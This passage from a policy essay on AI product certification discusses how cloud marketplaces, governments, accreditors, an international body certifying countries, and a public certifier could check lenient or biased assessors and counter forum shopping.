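The big cloud companies are the closest equivalent to the browser makers. If Microsoft, Amazon and Google stopped accepting one assessor's certificates from companies that list AI products in their online marketplaces, that assessor would lose many of its clients. They could also automate the check, as Microsoft already does in its purchasing software with suppliers' "Green" and "Red" status. But Google develops its own models, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so they have more to gain from a biased decision than a browser maker usually does.

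Governments are large buyers with fewer commercial conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want them to write audit requirements into public purchasing, especially for health and defence. Governments could publish a shared list of acceptable assessors and remove a firm from all their tenders at once. They would find it harder than Google did to keep politics out of the list. Insurers could also drop an assessor, but the market for AI insurance is still too small for this to do the firm much harm.

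Any of these buyers could copy the cut-off date by rejecting an assessor's certificates for new AI models but accepting those already issued until the developer changed the product. Developers change their products so often that most would need a new assessor within months. That delay would be too long if the assessor had knowingly passed something dangerous, and buyers would have to reject its older certificates as well.

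The buyers would also need a public record to act on. Assessors could report to a common database when they discovered a mistake, when a client misled them or when a certified product caused serious harm. Without this record, a lenient assessor could move from one set of customers to the next.

Removing a certifier works only when sellers can turn to another one. Buyers could drop one of several ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers without much disruption. A buyer that stopped trusting AIUC would have to abandon AIUC-1 too. Dropping one of the few assessors of frontier models might leave a developer waiting for months.

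### Recognition between accreditors

The existing safeguard for certificates that cross borders is mutual recognition among national accreditors. With it, a buyer in Germany doesn't have to investigate the Kenyan certifier behind a supplier's certificate. It also helps a seller that one country's certifiers have refused for political reasons, since a certificate from another country should count just as much.

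Accreditors may be reluctant to criticise one another, so a lax one could go unchallenged. To guard against this, they could exchange random samples of certified AI systems and re-test them. If one country's certifiers passed systems that several others failed, the discrepancy would be hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

The entry standard for certifiers is hard to set. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from RTAU, a British government unit, recommends removing certifiers that perform badly rather than waiting for a scandal to force their removal. But it also warns that too high a standard would keep out start-ups with better methods. Provisional approval with frequent re-checks would let new firms in while limiting the damage if they performed badly.

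### Certifying countries

A more ambitious design would certify countries instead of companies. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards and was able to enforce them. The country's own regulator would still regulate its developers. They suggest, for example, that the standards require licences for training models with more than a set amount of computation, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips.

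Participating countries would use trade restrictions to press others to become certified. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The organisation could also make imposing these restrictions a condition of certification. Countries normally hesitate to punish a rule-breaker because each hopes another will bear the cost, but under this rule a country that failed to punish would risk losing its own certificate.

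Trager and colleagues borrowed parts of the design from the International Maritime Organization, its aviation equivalent ICAO, and the Financial Action Task Force, which puts countries with weak money-laundering controls on "black" and "grey" lists. They cite Kyrgyzstan as a case where such a system brought help as well as pressure. After ICAO audited the country in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to train its staff. If a country didn't have enough experts, the AI organisation could inspect companies itself, at the government's request, and leave the penalties to that government.

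This would directly counter forum shopping, because a developer could no longer escape strict rules by moving to a lax country and selling from there. It resembles the Paris MoU's flag lists but uses a ban instead of extra inspections. It would also share their main weakness, since a country that sold only to uncertified partners would have little reason to care about the ban.

The report itself raises several objections. Inspectors might carry trade secrets to rival countries, so domestic regulators would keep most of the sensitive information. The major powers disagree about AI more than about aviation safety, and might fight over control of the organisation. Software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods. If one large market left, others might follow, and the stricter version of the agreement could collapse.

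A ban on a whole country would also hurt careful developers there. Buyers might struggle to tell which products in a long supply chain had used AI from an uncertified country. The organisation's hardest test would be decertifying the United States or China when most members depended on their models. A smaller club of friendly countries could start sooner, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, but outsiders would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate. More than three years later, no such organisation exists.

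### Matching safeguards to problems

| Safeguard | Helps most with | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Re-checks of assessors' work | Payment by the client; weak liability | Tests that miss the danger; foreign assessors who are out of reach |
| Removal by large relying parties | Weak liability; forum shopping | Those parties can refuse unfairly |
| Mutual recognition among accreditors | Political refusal | Forum shopping, if one accreditor is lax |
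| Certification of countries | Forum shopping | Careful firms in uncertified countries |
| Pooled funds | Payment by the client | The fund administrator's power |
| Compulsory insurance for developers | Payment by the client; weak liability | Losses above the policy's limit |
| Ownership caps | Ownership | Influence through small stakes |
| Public alternative certifier | Refusal and delay | Political control; cost |

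Some of these safeguards conflict, because anything that helps a company escape an unfair refusal can also help it escape a fair one. Requiring certifiers to give written reasons for a refusal would ease this conflict. The refused company could still apply elsewhere, but the next certifier would have to read those reasons and explain why it disagreed. That would expose a company shopping for leniency, as well as a certifier that had no product-related reason for refusing.

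Better supervision is probably the most useful single addition, because evidence supports it and it doesn't require a treaty. But it would do little for a company refused by the only certifier, because inspectors mainly look for certifiers that were too lenient. Inspectors could include refused applications in their random samples at little extra cost.

### A public alternative

A public certifier could offer the same assessment as private ones, for a fee that covered its costs. A seller that AIUC had refused or kept waiting would then have an alternative, provided buyers accepted the public certificate as equivalent. No developer could buy the public certifier, and it would not need to please clients to keep their fees. Its prices and pass rates would also give outsiders a benchmark for judging private firms.

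Current proposals listed by the Center for Democracy and Technology include a government body that must approve every AI system before release. Such a body would itself be a chokepoint. A public certifier that competed with private ones would instead leave sellers a choice, so an official who abused its power would do less damage.

The public certifier would have to take ordinary applicants as well as those whom others had refused, because buyers would soon learn to distrust a certifier that took only refused applicants. If 40 of 100 refused products were sound, a good certifier that passed all 40 and a tenth of the 60 unsound ones would issue 46 certificates, six of them (13%) to unsound products. If another 1,000 companies applied without having been refused, and 5% of their products were unsound, the certifier would issue 1,001 certificates, only 11 of them (about 1%) to unsound products.

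Developers with good products would have little reason to join that larger group if the public certifier were slow. Budget cuts could also recreate the delays the certifier was meant to relieve. If it charged less than its work cost, it could drive out private assessors with better methods.

Public ownership also offers no protection against sanctions, because an American public certifier would have to obey them too. Several countries could jointly run a public certifier and require it to publish its reasons for any refusal, so that no single government could quietly exclude a company. Buyers in countries that stayed out could still use its certificates, but their governments would have no vote on whom it assessed.
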